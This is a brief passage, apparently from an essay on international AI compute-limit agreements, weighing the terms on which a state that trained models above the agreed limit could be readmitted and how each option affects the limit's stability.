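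The remaining members would then have to decide on what terms to readmit the state. If it could keep using its new models, the others would want to train equivalents before the limit applied again, and the limit would return at a higher level. If they refused to let it keep using those models, it would have little reason to stop training above the limit.
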